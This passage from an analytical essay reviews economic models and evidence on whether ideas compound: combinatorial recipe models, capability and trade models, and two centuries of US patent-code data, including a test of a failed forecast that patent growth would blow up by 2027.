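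In Jones's full model, researchers add ingredients at a rate proportional to N^φ, where N is the number of existing ingredients and φ is below 1, and the number of researchers grows with the population. If the number of researchers were constant and φ were 0, N would rise linearly, and with an exponential tail, so would the best result. The 2^N possible recipes offset the thin tail but don't make the best result improve at an accelerating rate.

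An agent that can test only a fixed number of recipes a year does much worse. At 1,000 tests a year, it needs about a year to test every recipe from 10 ingredients. Each further ingredient doubles the total time, so 20 ingredients take more than a thousand years. For this agent, the columns of the table show the best result after 10, 100 and 1,000 years. With an exponential tail, its best result improves by a third between year 1 and year 10, and by another quarter between year 10 and year 100. If its testing budget grows by 10 percent a year, its best result eventually rises by the same amount each year, so the percentage gain shrinks. Giving it 2,000 ingredients instead of 20 makes no difference, because it still makes the same number of draws from the same distribution.

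Jones avoids this slowdown by assuming that researchers can evaluate every recipe their ingredients allow. The 20th ingredient adds about 524,000 recipes and the 40th adds about 550 billion, but the expected number of new recipes that beat all earlier ones is about 0.7 in both cases. Serious development work per ingredient therefore stays constant, as long as ruling out the rest takes almost no effort.

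Jones suggests that people may be able to sort through a fast-growing number of recipes, since they can reject chicken ice cream at a glance and chess grandmasters often find the best move among a combinatorially growing number of lines. Research teams have also grown, perhaps because sorting has become harder. The psychohistory essay is more skeptical because, if sorting used real resources, those resources could grow only exponentially while the number of recipes grew faster, so progress would slow. The grandmaster example shows that people can skip most of a large space, but chess has fixed rules and a board that doesn't get bigger as the player improves.

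### A constant or a rising flow of ideas

Patent records can help test the two models, since steady economic growth goes with a constant yearly flow of valuable ideas in Kortum's model and a rising one in Jones's. Kortum built his model to fit patent counts that showed little trend while research employment grew rapidly. Jones looks at a longer record, in which US patents granted to American inventors rose from about 40,000 in 1985 to 186,000 in 2019, out of about 390,000 granted that year. He calculates that in Kortum's model the overall rise in patents would have made the economy grow eight times as fast, which didn't happen.

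Changes in patent law could explain some of the rise. Jones therefore also counts "breakthrough" patents, which differ from earlier patents and resemble later ones. Their yearly number rose fourfold between 1900 and 1980 and more than twentyfold over the whole century. It changed little from 1950 to 1980, then rose roughly eightfold by 2002. Patenting also grew outside computing. Between 1950 and 1990, before the largest surge in patenting, grants rose in 121 of 129 technology classes. The yearly number of academic publications has grown by 3.3 to 4.4 percent a year since 1970.

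Part of the disagreement is about whose patents to count. Kortum excluded foreign inventors because he was modelling an economy that relies on its own research, while Jones includes them because a country's growth depends on the ideas it uses, wherever they come from. But American inventors' patents have more than quadrupled since 1985, so the constant flow that Kortum set out to explain didn't last even by his own count. Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) presents a 45-year panel of US firms in which patents per unit of research input have risen, whereas Kortum's model predicts a fall.

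A rising flow of ideas doesn't show that old ideas speed up new ones, since the number of researchers also rose. Jones notes that patents per person were fairly stable from 1930 to 1990, which fits a φ of 0 in his model. Their rise since then fits a φ above 0. The recent rise is more relevant to the compounding claim, but changes in patent law make it harder to interpret.

### AI as a better guess

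Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, let the difficulty of sorting vary and ask what AI might do about it. They start with the knowledge that one researcher can use, which they set at N^φ out of a stock of N ideas, with φ between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5, a researcher can use 10 ideas out of 100 but only 100 out of 10,000. The usable ideas make M = 2^(N^φ) combinations, and the researcher's yearly finds are

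β(M^θ − 1)/θ

Here β is a general speed factor, unrelated to the β of the Pareto distribution. θ measures how strongly finds respond to extra combinations. When M is large, 1 percent more combinations yield about θ percent more finds. As θ approaches 0, the formula becomes β times the logarithm of M. Because that logarithm is proportional to N^φ, φ, which was introduced as a measure of access to knowledge, is then also the compounding exponent.

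The table below uses φ = 0.5 and β = 1.

| Stock of ideas | Ideas one researcher can use | Yearly finds if θ = 0 | Yearly finds if θ = 0.1 | Compounding exponent if θ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.9 | 10 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 20 | 13.9 | 30 | 0.9 |
| 1,600 | 40 | 27.7 | 150 | 1.5 |
| 6,400 | 80 | 55.5 | 2,550 | 2.8 |

With θ = 0, quadrupling the stock of ideas doubles the yearly finds, so the exponent stays at 0.5. With θ = 0.1, the exponent passes 1 somewhere between 400 and 1,600 ideas and keeps rising, so growth becomes explosive. A smaller positive θ delays this but doesn't prevent it.

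Agrawal and colleagues prevent the explosion by assuming that θ falls towards 0 as the stock grows, because the number of combinations eventually overwhelms any method of prediction. They also say they like this assumption because it avoids a growth rate that rises without limit, which would break "any reasonable growth model". Their model therefore rules out an explosion by assumption, so it gives no independent evidence that real growth will stay bounded.

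The psychohistory essay defends the assumption by calculating that 266 ideas can form about 10^80 combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. That is too many to check one by one, but a good predictor doesn't need to check them all. The calculation doesn't establish how quickly prediction gets worse as combinations include more ideas.

The value of θ also affects whether agents gain by pooling what they know. Suppose two researchers can each use 10 ideas, with no overlap. If θ is 0, they make 13.9 finds a year whether they work together or apart. If θ is 0.1, they make 20 finds apart and 30 together. Copies of a single AI agent would have the same 10 ideas and gain nothing from pooling them, but agents that had learned different things could benefit.

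### Does prediction change the exponent?

Agrawal and colleagues connect different AI tools to different parameters. A system such as Atomwise, which predicts which molecules might make useful drugs, raises β or θ. Raising β speeds up discovery without changing the exponent. Raising θ also increases the exponent, but only until growing complexity offsets the gain. A tool that helps researchers find existing knowledge, such as a search engine for scientific papers, raises φ and has a permanent effect. If the number of researchers grows by 1 percent a year and they never duplicate each other's work, raising φ from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts long-run growth from 2 percent to 2.5 percent. Tools for finding existing knowledge therefore do more for long-run growth than tools for predicting useful combinations, although the model keeps φ below 1 in either case.

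In the search for a single best result, a one-time improvement in prediction also gives an agent a head start. Suppose better screening makes each test worth 100 random ones. An agent running 1,000 tests a year then achieves in its first year what would otherwise take a century. In its second year it can expect 0.7 further improvements, the same number as in its second year without the screening.

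Prediction changes the exponent permanently only if it keeps improving as the agent's knowledge grows. The note *Innovation as a search process* shows what this could look like in Kortum's model. With a fixed number of researchers and an unchanging distribution of ideas, growth falls to zero. But people who know the current technology don't keep considering ideas from a century ago. If the lowest quality they consider is always a tenth of the current best, and the Pareto exponent is 2, then one discovery in 100 beats the current best, however good that is. Those that do are on average twice as good. Growth is then exponential with fixed effort, so φ equals 1.

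This result depends entirely on the assumption that the search keeps pace. If a 1 percent rise in the best raised the lowest quality considered by only half a percent, φ would be 0 for the same Pareto exponent. The note also assumes that the lowest quality considered never exceeds the current best, which prevents growth from accelerating beyond a steady percentage rate.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

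Recent models mostly add people's incentives or the spread of knowledge to these mechanisms. In *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026), firms choose how different the ideas they combine are. Combinations of distant ideas fail more often but bring larger advances when they succeed. AI makes these combinations relatively easier, which encourages firms to combine ideas that are further apart. But a firm's rivals also have AI, so its invention becomes obsolete sooner and a big advance earns less.

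Under some conditions, automating more of the research at first leads firms to pursue more distant ideas, but past a threshold they move back towards nearby ones. Growth may still rise because finds come more often, or it may rise and then fall as the finds get smaller. New ideas could therefore come faster and faster while progress slows. Bazzichi and colleagues report that Joshua Gans found the opposite order in two papers from 2025, with modest AI favouring incremental work and only very capable AI favouring novelty. Neither approach shows that more AI always means faster growth.

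*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) considers experts who inherit skill and draw a fixed number of new ideas each period. Growth lasts if those ideas come from a fat-tailed distribution and fades if they come from a thin-tailed one. *The Post Science Paradigm of Scientific Discovery* (2025) speculates that AI could make ideas and their evaluation so cheap that the number of draws grows faster than exponentially, which would overcome a thin tail in Jones's framework. That would require the cost per evaluation to fall, or the budget to grow, at an ever faster rate.

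*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) models ideas in research papers as a series of S-curves. A breakthrough opens up a limited set of new ideas, which researchers work through quickly at first and then more slowly. The number of active ideas may then shrink until another breakthrough arrives. If the curve is logistic and research effort is constant, φ is about 0.9 when researchers have found a tenth of the available ideas, 0 when they have found half, and −2 when they have found three quarters. Someone who measured only the early part of the curve would conclude that the number of ideas grows almost exponentially.

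The paper treats the timing of the next breakthrough as largely unpredictable, so its curves can't show how long a slowdown will last. Teng asks whether recombining familiar ideas crowds out fundamentally new ones, which are the most likely to start another curve.

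## How much one more capability adds to those already held

The letters a, b, c and d can spell 10 English words. Adding e raises the total to 28, and then adding l raises it to 82. *How much can we influence the rate of innovation?* (Fink and Reeves, 2019) uses this example to show how more products become possible as components are added. Several studies have measured how many more products a component makes possible when more components are already available. They take a list of existing products and count how many could be made with only some of the components.

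### Words, recipes and software

Fink, Reeves and colleagues (2017), in *Serendipity and strategy in rapid innovation*, used three lists: 79,258 English words spelled with 26 letters, 56,498 recipes that use 381 ingredients, and 1,158 software products built with 993 tools. They defined the usefulness of a letter, ingredient or tool as the number of words, recipes or software products one can make with it but not without it. They calculated how usefulness changes as the stock of components grows, averaging over every order in which one could acquire them.

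In products that need s components, a component's usefulness grows roughly as n^(s−1), where n is the number of components held. This is because the component needs s − 1 partners. When the stock doubles, the chance of holding any particular partner also doubles, so the chance of holding all of them rises by a factor of 2^(s−1). An ingredient becomes 4 times as useful in three-ingredient recipes and 128 times as useful in eight-ingredient ones. (The exact rule replaces n^(s−1) with C(n, s)/n, which gives nearly the same result when n is much larger than s.)

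A cook with only the first 127 of the 381 ingredients in alphabetical order, from almond to fenugreek, can make 597 recipes, about 1 percent of the total. The cook has a third of the ingredients, so each ingredient in a recipe has about a one-in-three chance of being available. The cook can therefore make about a third of the one-ingredient recipes, a ninth of the two-ingredient recipes and one in 6,600 of the eight-ingredient recipes. On average, the first 127 ingredients add fewer than 5 recipes each, and the other 254 add 220 each.

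The rule is a theorem about counting, so it would hold for any list of recipes. The data only determine how steep the rise is, through the number of components the products need. Fink and Reeves demonstrated this by joining all the recipes into one long strip of ingredients and cutting it into 55,000 new recipes with an average length of eight. If every new recipe has exactly eight ingredients, their formula implies that a third of the ingredients is enough to make about 8 of them. If the lengths vary widely around eight, following a Poisson distribution, the number is about 266. The difference comes from a few simple products, which matter most early on, when hardly anything else can be made.

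These figures are averages over random orders, but people don't acquire components at random. Egg appears in 20,951 of the recipes and angelica in one. A cook who left angelica until last would gain one recipe from it, whereas a randomly chosen last ingredient would add about 1,200 on average. Similarly, 749 of the software products use Google Analytics and one uses GoDaddy, a web-hosting service. If an agent learns the most widely useful skills first, the value of each new skill may rise for a while and then fall.

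### Why the most useful component changes

Cocoa appears in more recipes than cayenne in the small kitchen (89 to 43), but in fewer in the full kitchen (4,801 to 7,950). Recipes with cayenne average 10.6 ingredients, while those with cocoa average 7.2, so cayenne needs more other ingredients before it becomes useful.

Fink and colleagues show that the small kitchen already contains some evidence of this reversal. They group its recipes by number of ingredients, s, and multiply the count in each group by 3^(s−1), because the full kitchen is three times as large. This predicts 3,569 recipes for cayenne and 1,485 for cocoa, which correctly ranks cayenne first, but both figures are less than half the true ones. The forecast also depends heavily on a single eight-ingredient cayenne recipe, which contributes 2,187 of the 3,569.

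A short-sighted strategy for choosing components picks whatever adds the most products now, and a far-sighted one picks whatever will be most useful once the stock of components is large. For words, the two perform almost equally well. For recipes, the short-sighted strategy makes twice as many at first, but the far-sighted one later leads by the same factor. For software, the short-sighted strategy is ahead by a factor of about ten early on but ends up behind.

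The strategies differ most for software because some tools appear mainly in simple products and others mainly in very complex ones. Letters appear in words of similar complexity, so their ranking hardly changes. An agent that learns whatever helps most with its current tasks follows the short-sighted strategy. A short test would make that strategy look better than it is.

### Countries and the quiescence trap

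Hausmann and Hidalgo apply similar reasoning to countries in *The Network Structure of Economic Output* (2011). They use "capabilities" to mean inputs that a country can't easily import, such as specialised skills, infrastructure and regulations. In their model, a country can make a product only if it has every capability the product needs.

Suppose the world has A capabilities and P products, and each product needs any given capability with probability q. A country with N capabilities can then expect to make this many products:

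P(1 − q + qN/A)^A

The expression in brackets is the chance that the product either doesn't need a particular capability (1 − q) or needs it and the country has it (qN/A). Raising this to the power A gives the chance that the country has every capability the product needs.

The following table uses one of the sets of values that Hausmann and Hidalgo fitted to trade data, with 80 capabilities, 772 products and q = 0.18.

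| Capabilities held | Products the country can make | Products added by one more capability |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 60 | 20 | 4 |
| 70 | 126 | 25 |
| 79 | 645 | 127 |

One more capability increases a country's number of products by about 20 percent in every row. That adds almost no products for a country with 40 capabilities and a great many for a country with 70. If a country acquired exactly one capability a year, its number of products would grow exponentially.

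Hausmann and Hidalgo call the flat early part of this curve the "quiescence trap". In their example, the average product needs 30 of 50 capabilities. A country with five gets nothing from one or two more, and probably nothing from 10 or even 15 more, because it would still lack some that the simplest products need. It has little reason to acquire any of them, so it stays where it is. Providing one missing capability from outside is least likely to help the most deeply trapped countries, because they lack so many others. The trap deepens as products need a larger share of the world's capabilities, or as the number of capabilities in the world grows.

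Nobody observes these capabilities directly, so Hausmann and Hidalgo infer their number from exports. One of their data sets covers 129 countries and 772 products, and the other covers 232 countries and 5,109 products. They count a country as an exporter of a product if the product's share of the country's exports is at least as large as its share of world trade, or at least half as large in a looser version. They then look for values that reproduce three patterns:

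- the share of all possible country–product pairs that occur, which ranges from 8.5 to 19.6 percent
- the tendency of countries with many exports to sell products that few others sell
- how often the same countries export the same two products

The model fits best with 65 to 80 capabilities in total. In those fits, the average country has 86 to 89 percent of the capabilities, and the average product needs 17 to 30 percent.

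With these values, the trap is strong, but the fit is weak evidence that it exists. Returns rise in the model because it assumes that one missing capability blocks a product completely and that the capabilities countries have are unrelated to the ones products need. The trade data only indicate how strong the effect would be if both assumptions were true. The model also produced far too little variation in how many products countries export. It did better once Hausmann and Hidalgo gave each country its own stock of capabilities, but they calculated each stock from the number of products the country exports. Real countries also tend to move into products close to the ones they already make, so they don't pick up capabilities at random. That should make the trap easier to escape.

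A country with more capabilities can even make fewer products. The richest countries make a narrower range of goods than moderately rich ones, a pattern economists call "the hump". Van Dam and Frenken (2019), in *Variety, Complexity and Economic Development*, explain it by assuming that countries drop their simplest products as wages rise. Suppose a combination of s capabilities has a probability of 1/2^s of making a viable product, and a country keeps only products that use all its capabilities or up to five fewer. The expected number of products then peaks at about 14 when the country has 8 capabilities and falls below 4 when it has 15. The country could still make the products it dropped, so counting its current products understates what it can make. Similarly, counting the tasks an agent performs can understate what it can do if its owner has stopped giving it easy ones.

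### Turning combinations into components

Unlike the studies above, *The mathematical structure of innovation* (Fink and Teimouri, 2019) examines what happens when products themselves become components. Fink and Teimouri use 38,970 English words, the same 56,498 recipes and 1,363 drug therapies made from 901 individual drugs. For each combination of components, they ask whether adding it to the pool as a single new component would increase the number of products that someone could make from a random draw of components. They call adding a combination in this way "technological recursion".

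Their simplest example again uses the ten words that a, b, c and d can spell. They add "ad" as a fifth piece and use it in every word that contains both a and d.

| Pieces drawn at random | Expected words without the "ad" piece | Expected words with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 4 | 10 | 6.6 |

The new piece, "ad", helps with small draws because it supplies two letters at once. It hurts with larger draws, partly because it takes the place of another letter and partly because, in the model, one can no longer spell "dad" with a separate a and d. An agent that builds a new component from its own parts keeps those parts, so it avoids both losses. It gains no new words, because it could already spell all ten, but it no longer has to assemble "ad" each time, which could leave more of its budget for other trials.

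Among combinations of up to five components, only 4,426 of 128,413 letter combinations and 9,839 of 65 million ingredient combinations increase the number of products. The share is much higher for drugs, at 1,381 of 3,130. Of the combinations that help, 97 to 99 percent are complete products, such as whole words, rather than fragments. Fink and Teimouri conclude that new technologies come from combining existing ones.

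The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because it counts a complete product as helpful even if that product isn't part of any other. For example, "cab" isn't part of any other word on the list of ten. Yet if "cab" becomes a single piece, the expected number of words from drawing one piece at random rises from 0.25 to 0.4, because "cab" itself now takes only one piece to spell. The data contain 1,381 drug combinations that help and 1,363 therapies. These similar totals suggest that nearly every therapy passes the test, whether or not it is part of another one.

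Fink and Teimouri get better evidence by repeating the step for 20 rounds, each time adding the pair that helps most to the pool and choosing the next pair from the enlarged pool. The number of products that someone can make from a random draw rises 2-fold to 28-fold, depending on the list. Sometimes the best pair includes a pair from an earlier round, so components do build on one another. Adding too many combinations reduces the number of products, because most combinations are nearly useless and crowd out the basic parts. Fink and Teimouri choose their pairs by looking at existing products, whereas an inventor has to guess which parts future products will need.

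### From higher returns to faster gains

The three lists and the trade model all support the claim that an added capability is worth more when more are already held, at least until the best components have been acquired. All four also have a fixed set of possible products. Once a cook has all 381 ingredients, there are no more recipes to unlock, however steeply the number of recipes was rising just before. Real lists of products grow, but these studies don't show how quickly.

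None of these studies measures how fast anyone acquires capabilities. Fink and Reeves use "innovation rate" to mean the growth in products as components are added, so a cook who buys one ingredient a week would follow the same curve as a cook who buys ten. Hidalgo and Hausmann (2009) first presented the capability model in *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity*, where they state that it "says nothing of the processes whereby countries accumulate capabilities". They did find that a country's exports in 1992 helped predict what kinds of products it had added by 2000, but this finding concerns the direction of change rather than its speed.

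Higher returns could still speed up acquisition by strengthening the incentive to invest. Suppose that, for the country in the table above, a new capability costs as much as 10 products earn. With 64 capabilities, the next one adds about 8 products, so it isn't worth buying. With 65, the next one adds about 10 and every later one adds more, so buying is worthwhile from then on, and the pace depends on how much the country can afford. Fink and Reeves describe something similar in people learning software. Each new command takes effort to learn, and people are liable to give up if it doesn't let them do enough new tasks.

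A larger stock of capabilities can also pay for its own growth, as in Weitzman's model. Suppose every 20 products earn enough to buy one capability a year. Starting from 60 capabilities, the same country would take about 4.6 years to reach 70 and only 0.7 years more to reach 80, where the list ends. This assumes that the hundredth product earns as much as the first, but it would probably earn less because products compete for the same workers and customers.

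Hidalgo and Stojkoski (2025), in *The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, build a more careful version of this loop, in which economies reinvest part of their output in capabilities. In the simplest case there is one capability, whose availability r runs from 0 to 1:

dr/dt = γ(1 − r)(1 − q + qr)

Here γ is the share of output that the economy reinvests, and q is how strongly production depends on the capability. The last bracket is output, which rises with r, and the factor 1 − r slows growth as the capability approaches its maximum. If q is 0.9, growth starts at 0.1γ, peaks at 0.28γ when r is 0.44, and falls to 0.09γ when r is 0.9. If q is below 0.5, growth slows from the start.

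In a stricter version, an economy that completely lacks a necessary capability produces nothing. If production depends fully on the capability, growth is γr²(1 − r). A small stock grows at a rate proportional to its square, as in the pairwise model. Growth speeds up until r reaches two-thirds, then slows.

Hidalgo and Stojkoski compare their model with data on international trade from 2002 to 2022, payrolls in American cities and employment in Brazilian regions. As they predicted, simple activities grew fastest in less complex economies and complex activities grew fastest in more complex ones. Their curve explains between 16 and 40 percent of the variation, slightly less than the best of the standard curves they tried. They had to use export and employment patterns as stand-ins for capabilities, so they didn't directly measure how fast capabilities accumulate.

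The incentive and the reinvestment both work by increasing effort, so they can make capabilities arrive faster even if φ is 0. Neither helps an agent with a fixed budget unless some of its products reduce the effort needed to acquire the next capability, as a program that automatically tests new scripts might.

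## Two centuries of patents

The lists of words, recipes and exports were fixed, but the stock of technologies grows, and patents record that growth. The United States has granted patents since 1790, and its examiners label each one with the technologies that make the invention new.

### How a patent records a combination

The labels are called technology codes. Code 505/160, for example, belongs to class 505, superconductor technology, and covers its use in measuring or testing systems above 30 kelvin. In *Invention as a combinatorial process*, Youn, Strumsky and colleagues (2015) treat each code as a building block and each set of codes on a patent as a combination. At the time of their study, there were 474 classes and about 161,000 codes.

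*Mega Firms and New Technology* gives an example of a new combination, a patent that Nike applied for in 2006 on a wireless device in T-shirts and shoes that lets athletes monitor their vital signs. No earlier patent had combined the code for wireless signalling with the codes for footwear and clothing.

Codes suit this purpose because US law limits each patent to a single invention made of a few closely connected parts. Nobody can patent a whole aeroplane, and the Wright brothers' 1906 patent for a "flying machine" covers a way of controlling one. But examiners code only the parts that help make the invention new. Nike's shoe also needs rubber and a battery, which may have no code on the patent. Codes also vary in how much they cover. One is "Chain", while another refers to a single layer in one kind of transistor.

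Patents also cite earlier patents, but Youn and colleagues point out that these citations mark the legal boundary between one claim and another, so the inventor may not have built on the cited patent at all. In *Technological novelty profile and invention's future impact*, Kim, Cerigo and colleagues (2016) also prefer codes for identifying an invention's parts. They use citations to measure a patent's later influence.

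Neither measure includes failures. An inventor who tries 99 combinations without success and patents the hundredth leaves one entry in the record, just like an inventor who succeeds on the first attempt.

### A constant share of new combinations

Youn and colleagues found that 77 percent of the patents from 1790 to 2010 have two or more codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one code, but by the end of the period about 12 percent did.

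Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, codes and combinations all grew exponentially. After that, far fewer new codes appeared, while patents and combinations kept growing together. There were already about 150,000 codes by the late nineteenth century, and the number has grown by only about 7 percent since then.

Some of this slowdown may come from the way the patent office keeps its records. When examiners create a code, they also apply it to older patents that contain the same technology. If they create a code for a type of insulation in 1950 and find that insulation in a patent from 1868, the data will show the code as starting in 1868. This keeps definitions consistent across two centuries, but it makes building blocks appear to arrive earlier. Recent years also lack codes for technologies whose importance nobody has recognised yet. The true slowdown is therefore probably milder than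 the measured one, though the code counts alone can't show by how much.

By contrast, the share of patents that introduce a new combination of codes has held steady at about 60 percent. The other 40 percent reuse a combination from an earlier patent. At that rate, 100,000 patents a year bring about 60,000 new combinations and 200,000 bring about 120,000, regardless of how many combinations are already on record.

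The ratio stayed constant as the number of patents rose into the millions. It should have fallen if inventors were running out of combinations, and one might expect it to have risen if each new combination made the next one easier to find. The constant ratio is evidence against both views, and it matches the urn model with triggering stronger than reinforcement, where φ is 0.

But the ratio is a poor test for acceleration, because a patent can add at most one new combination. Even if every patent had a new set of codes, the ratio would rise only from 0.6 to 1. The record also leaves out failures, so 0.6 isn't the success rate of inventors' trials. Inventors could have become ten times faster or slower at finding patentable combinations without changing the ratio.

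Originality may also have declined even though the ratio stayed constant. The average number of codes per patent has risen slowly, which makes exact repeats less likely. Ten codes form 10 sets of one but 120 sets of three, so an inventor who picked codes at random would repeat a set of three much less often than a single code. If the ratio stayed at 0.6 while the sets got larger, inventors may have become more repetitive in other respects.

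The balance between new and reused combinations has stayed steady for 200 years. Youn and colleagues suggest this may mean that invention has been nearly optimal, but the balance could also have stayed steady if inventors had explored too little, or too much, the whole time.

### Combinations that nobody has used

Far more combinations are possible than appear in the record. The 161,000 codes can form about 13 billion pairs and 700 trillion sets of three. Kim and colleagues count 8.9 million utility patents, the ordinary patents for inventions, up to the end of 2014. At 0.6 new combinations per patent, those would contain about 5.3 million combinations, fewer than one for every 100 million possible sets of three.

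The gap has widened even though new codes have become rare, because patents now combine more codes. Going from sets of three codes to sets of four multiplies the number of possible combinations by about 40,000. Youn and colleagues conclude that the occasional new code seems more than enough to keep recombination going.

The size of the gap is very weak evidence of how many useful combinations remain. If one in a billion sets of three were useful, there would be only 700,000 useful ones, far fewer than inventors have already patented. If one in a million were useful, there would be 700 million. In both cases, almost all possible combinations would go unused. Youn and colleagues give exploding prosthetics and espresso-making toothbrushes as examples of combinations that nobody is likely to want.

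Inventors also don't search the space at random. Forty percent of patents reuse an earlier combination, which a random search would almost never do. A few codes and combinations appear very often, and most appear rarely. Youn and colleagues suggest that training, markets and past choices keep inventors on established paths. Some unused combinations may therefore be valuable but overlooked, though counting patents can't distinguish these from combinations that inventors tried and abandoned.

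### New combinations of familiar parts

A combination of codes counts as new if it differs from every earlier combination by even one code. A patent that adds a fifth code to four that have appeared together a thousand times counts the same as one that joins two unrelated fields.

Youn and colleagues call a combination narrow if all its codes belong to the same class. Before 1930, about half of the patents with several codes were narrow. The share fell to about 30 percent in the decades after the Second World War, then rose from around 1970 back to about 50 percent. Narrow or nearly narrow combinations aren't necessarily minor, though. The patent on the recombinant DNA technique, a foundation of modern biotechnology, has 24 codes, 20 of them from one class.

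Clancy (2018), in *Combinations of technology in US patents, 1926–2009*, also finds that the connections patents make between technologies have become increasingly less novel since the 1950s. In Clancy's account, researchers learn which components work together from earlier successes, so each novel connection gives them more to try. Without enough novel connections, they can run out of ideas. A steady flow of familiar combinations might use up opportunities faster than it creates them, which is a reason to consider the quality of combinations as well as their number.

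Kim and colleagues measure how surprising each pair of technologies is. Suppose technology A appears in 20 of 41 patents and B in 16. If examiners had assigned the codes at random, the two would appear together in about 7.8 patents. Appearing together in only one would be about 4.3 standard deviations below that, making the pair very unusual. Kim and colleagues repeated this calculation for every year from 1836 to 2014 and found that new combinations consist mostly of conventional pairs. But the gap between a typical pair and the most unusual pair within a combination has widened. Pairs of classes that appear together for the first time have also become more surprising since about 1980.

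This is compatible with Clancy's result, since inventors could be relying more on familiar connections while the few new links they make join more distant fields. The number of patents could also explain part of the widening. With 100 times as many patents in the same proportions, the pair in the example would be about 43 standard deviations from its expected value instead of 4.3, even though the combination would be no more unusual.

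Kim and colleagues also found that patents from 1976 to 2001 received more citations in the first five years after publication if they added a new element to a conventional core. This fits the idea that old knowledge helps inventors make new things, but it doesn't show that they make them faster, because an invention can attract many citations even if it took longer to find than its predecessors did.

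### How quickly old technologies fall out of use

In the ageing models of Solé and colleagues, growth can explode only if old inventions stay useful for long enough. Patent codes suggest that technologies last a very long time. Youn and colleagues found that 89 percent of all codes appeared on patents applied for after the start of 2000, and 81.5 percent on those from 2005 onwards. About 99 percent have never gone unused for more than seven years. Older codes were used about as often as newer ones.

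This is a fairly easy standard to meet, however. With about 200,000 patents a year and three or four codes on each, an average code would appear about four times a year, so a technology could lose most of its importance and still appear once every few years.

By contrast, Youn and colleagues note that a 2007 study by Sergi Valverde, Solé and two co-authors found that patents attract fewer citations as they age, although patents that already have many citations tend to attract more. This can be consistent with the finding about codes because a code names a general function, while a citation names a particular document. Inventors still use chains, but they have little reason to cite a chain patent from 1880 when many later patents describe better ones.

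The explosive case needs components that keep multiplying and age slowly. The number of codes has hardly grown since the late nineteenth century, although they do age slowly. Patents have multiplied, but people cite old ones less. As in the models, whether citations decline fast enough to prevent an explosion depends on the exact shape of the decline.

An agent's skills could show the same split. The ability to extract a table from a document may stay useful for decades, while any particular script for doing it is soon replaced by a better one. The agent's stock of skills will therefore seem to grow and age quickly if its developers count scripts, but slowly if they count abilities.

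### The forecast of a blow-up in 2027

Solé and colleagues compared the yearly number of new patents with the total number so far, using US data from 1835 to 2010. During the Industrial Revolution, the yearly number rose roughly in proportion to the total, an exponent of 1. From then until the 1990s the exponent was about 0.5. In the last period it was about 2, as in the pairwise model. (That is the figure in their text, while the caption to their graph gives 3/2.)

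To find a blow-up date, they tried different years and kept the one that best fit the recent data, which was 2027. In the resulting curve, the total is proportional to 1/(years left)^0.87, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.15.

Official counts now cover most of the time between the end of their data and the predicted date. *U.S. Granted Patents* (2021), published in FRED by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives the patent office's yearly figures up to 2020. *Knowledge and Technology Transfer*, from the US government's statistics centre for science and engineering (NCSES), gives counts for later years, up to 2024. *The Surprising Headline of 2025*, by the patent law scholar Crouch (2025), puts the 2025 figure at about 325,800.

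The table adds these yearly grants to Kim and colleagues' total for 2014. It compares the result with a curve that starts from the actual total in 2010 and follows the fitted path to 2027.

| Year | Utility patents granted that year | Actual total by the end of the year | Total on the 2027 curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 219,614 | 7.8 million | 7.8 million |
| 2014 | 300,678 | 8.9 million | 9.9 million |
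| 2019 | 354,430 | 10.5 million | 15.1 million |
| 2024 | 326,000 | 12.1 million | 35.4 million |
| 2025 | 325,800 | 12.4 million | 50.4 million |

Yearly patent grants peaked in 2019 and have since fallen by about 8 percent. To stay on the curve, the patent office would have had to grant about 15 million patents in 2025.

The forecast failed because the exponent depends heavily on the years chosen. One can estimate the exponent simply by comparing only the first and last years of a period. For example, if the total rises by 10 percent and yearly grants rise by 21 percent, the exponent is 2, because 1.1² = 1.21.

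| Period | Rise in the total | Change in yearly grants | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1998 | 13% | +51% | 3.4 |
| 1998–2009 | 30% | +13% | 0.5 |
| 2009–2014 | 17% | +80% | 3.8 |
| 2014–2019 | 18% | +18% | 1.0 |
| 2019–2025 | 19% | −8% | −0.5 |

From 1992 to 2010, the last year of Solé and colleagues' data, the same method gives an exponent of 1.95, very close to theirs. But grants jumped by 31 percent in 2010. If the data had stopped in 2009, the exponent would have been 1.4.

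The date changes even more. With data up to 2009, the simple equation puts the blow-up around 2125, and with data up to 2010, around 2048. Both dates differ from 2027 because Solé and colleagues fitted a curve to many years rather than comparing two. An estimate that moves by more than 70 years when one year of data is added isn't much use as a forecast.

Solé and colleagues themselves warned that the patent office's policies had caused sudden changes in the data, and they built their ageing models partly to explain why the three periods differ. The flat yearly grants since 2019 look like the straight-line growth in their model with exponential ageing, but six years are too few to tell a lasting pattern from a temporary pause.

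### Inventors, law and the patent office

Effort wasn't fixed, so none of these exponents is the compounding exponent φ. If the number of inventors grows as the total raised to the power a, the measured exponent is φ + a. An exponent of 2 could therefore mean that φ is 2 and the number of inventors is constant, or that φ is 1 and the number of inventors doubles whenever the total doubles.

Solé and colleagues' middle period, which has an exponent of 0.5, includes 1950 to 1993, when the number of researchers in five leading economies rose more than eightfold. The value of φ for the middle period is therefore probably well below 0.5. Estimating it would require a measure of the research behind each patent.

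The organisation of research changed as well. According to *Inventing modern invention* (2024), almost all of the rise in teamwork among American inventors between 1920 and 1945 was in firms and industrial research laboratories. These laboratories produced a disproportionate share of the inventions that combined technologies in radically new ways, especially when teams filed the patents. A larger stock of technologies may have made such laboratories worthwhile, but the new combinations also depended on companies paying for the laboratories.

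Many inventors counted in the US data work elsewhere. NCSES reports that patents with foreign owners rose from about 78,000 in 2004 to 174,000 in 2024, when they made up more than half of the total. When a Korean company starts seeking US patents for inventions it would have made anyway, the US count rises without any change in the world's rate of invention.

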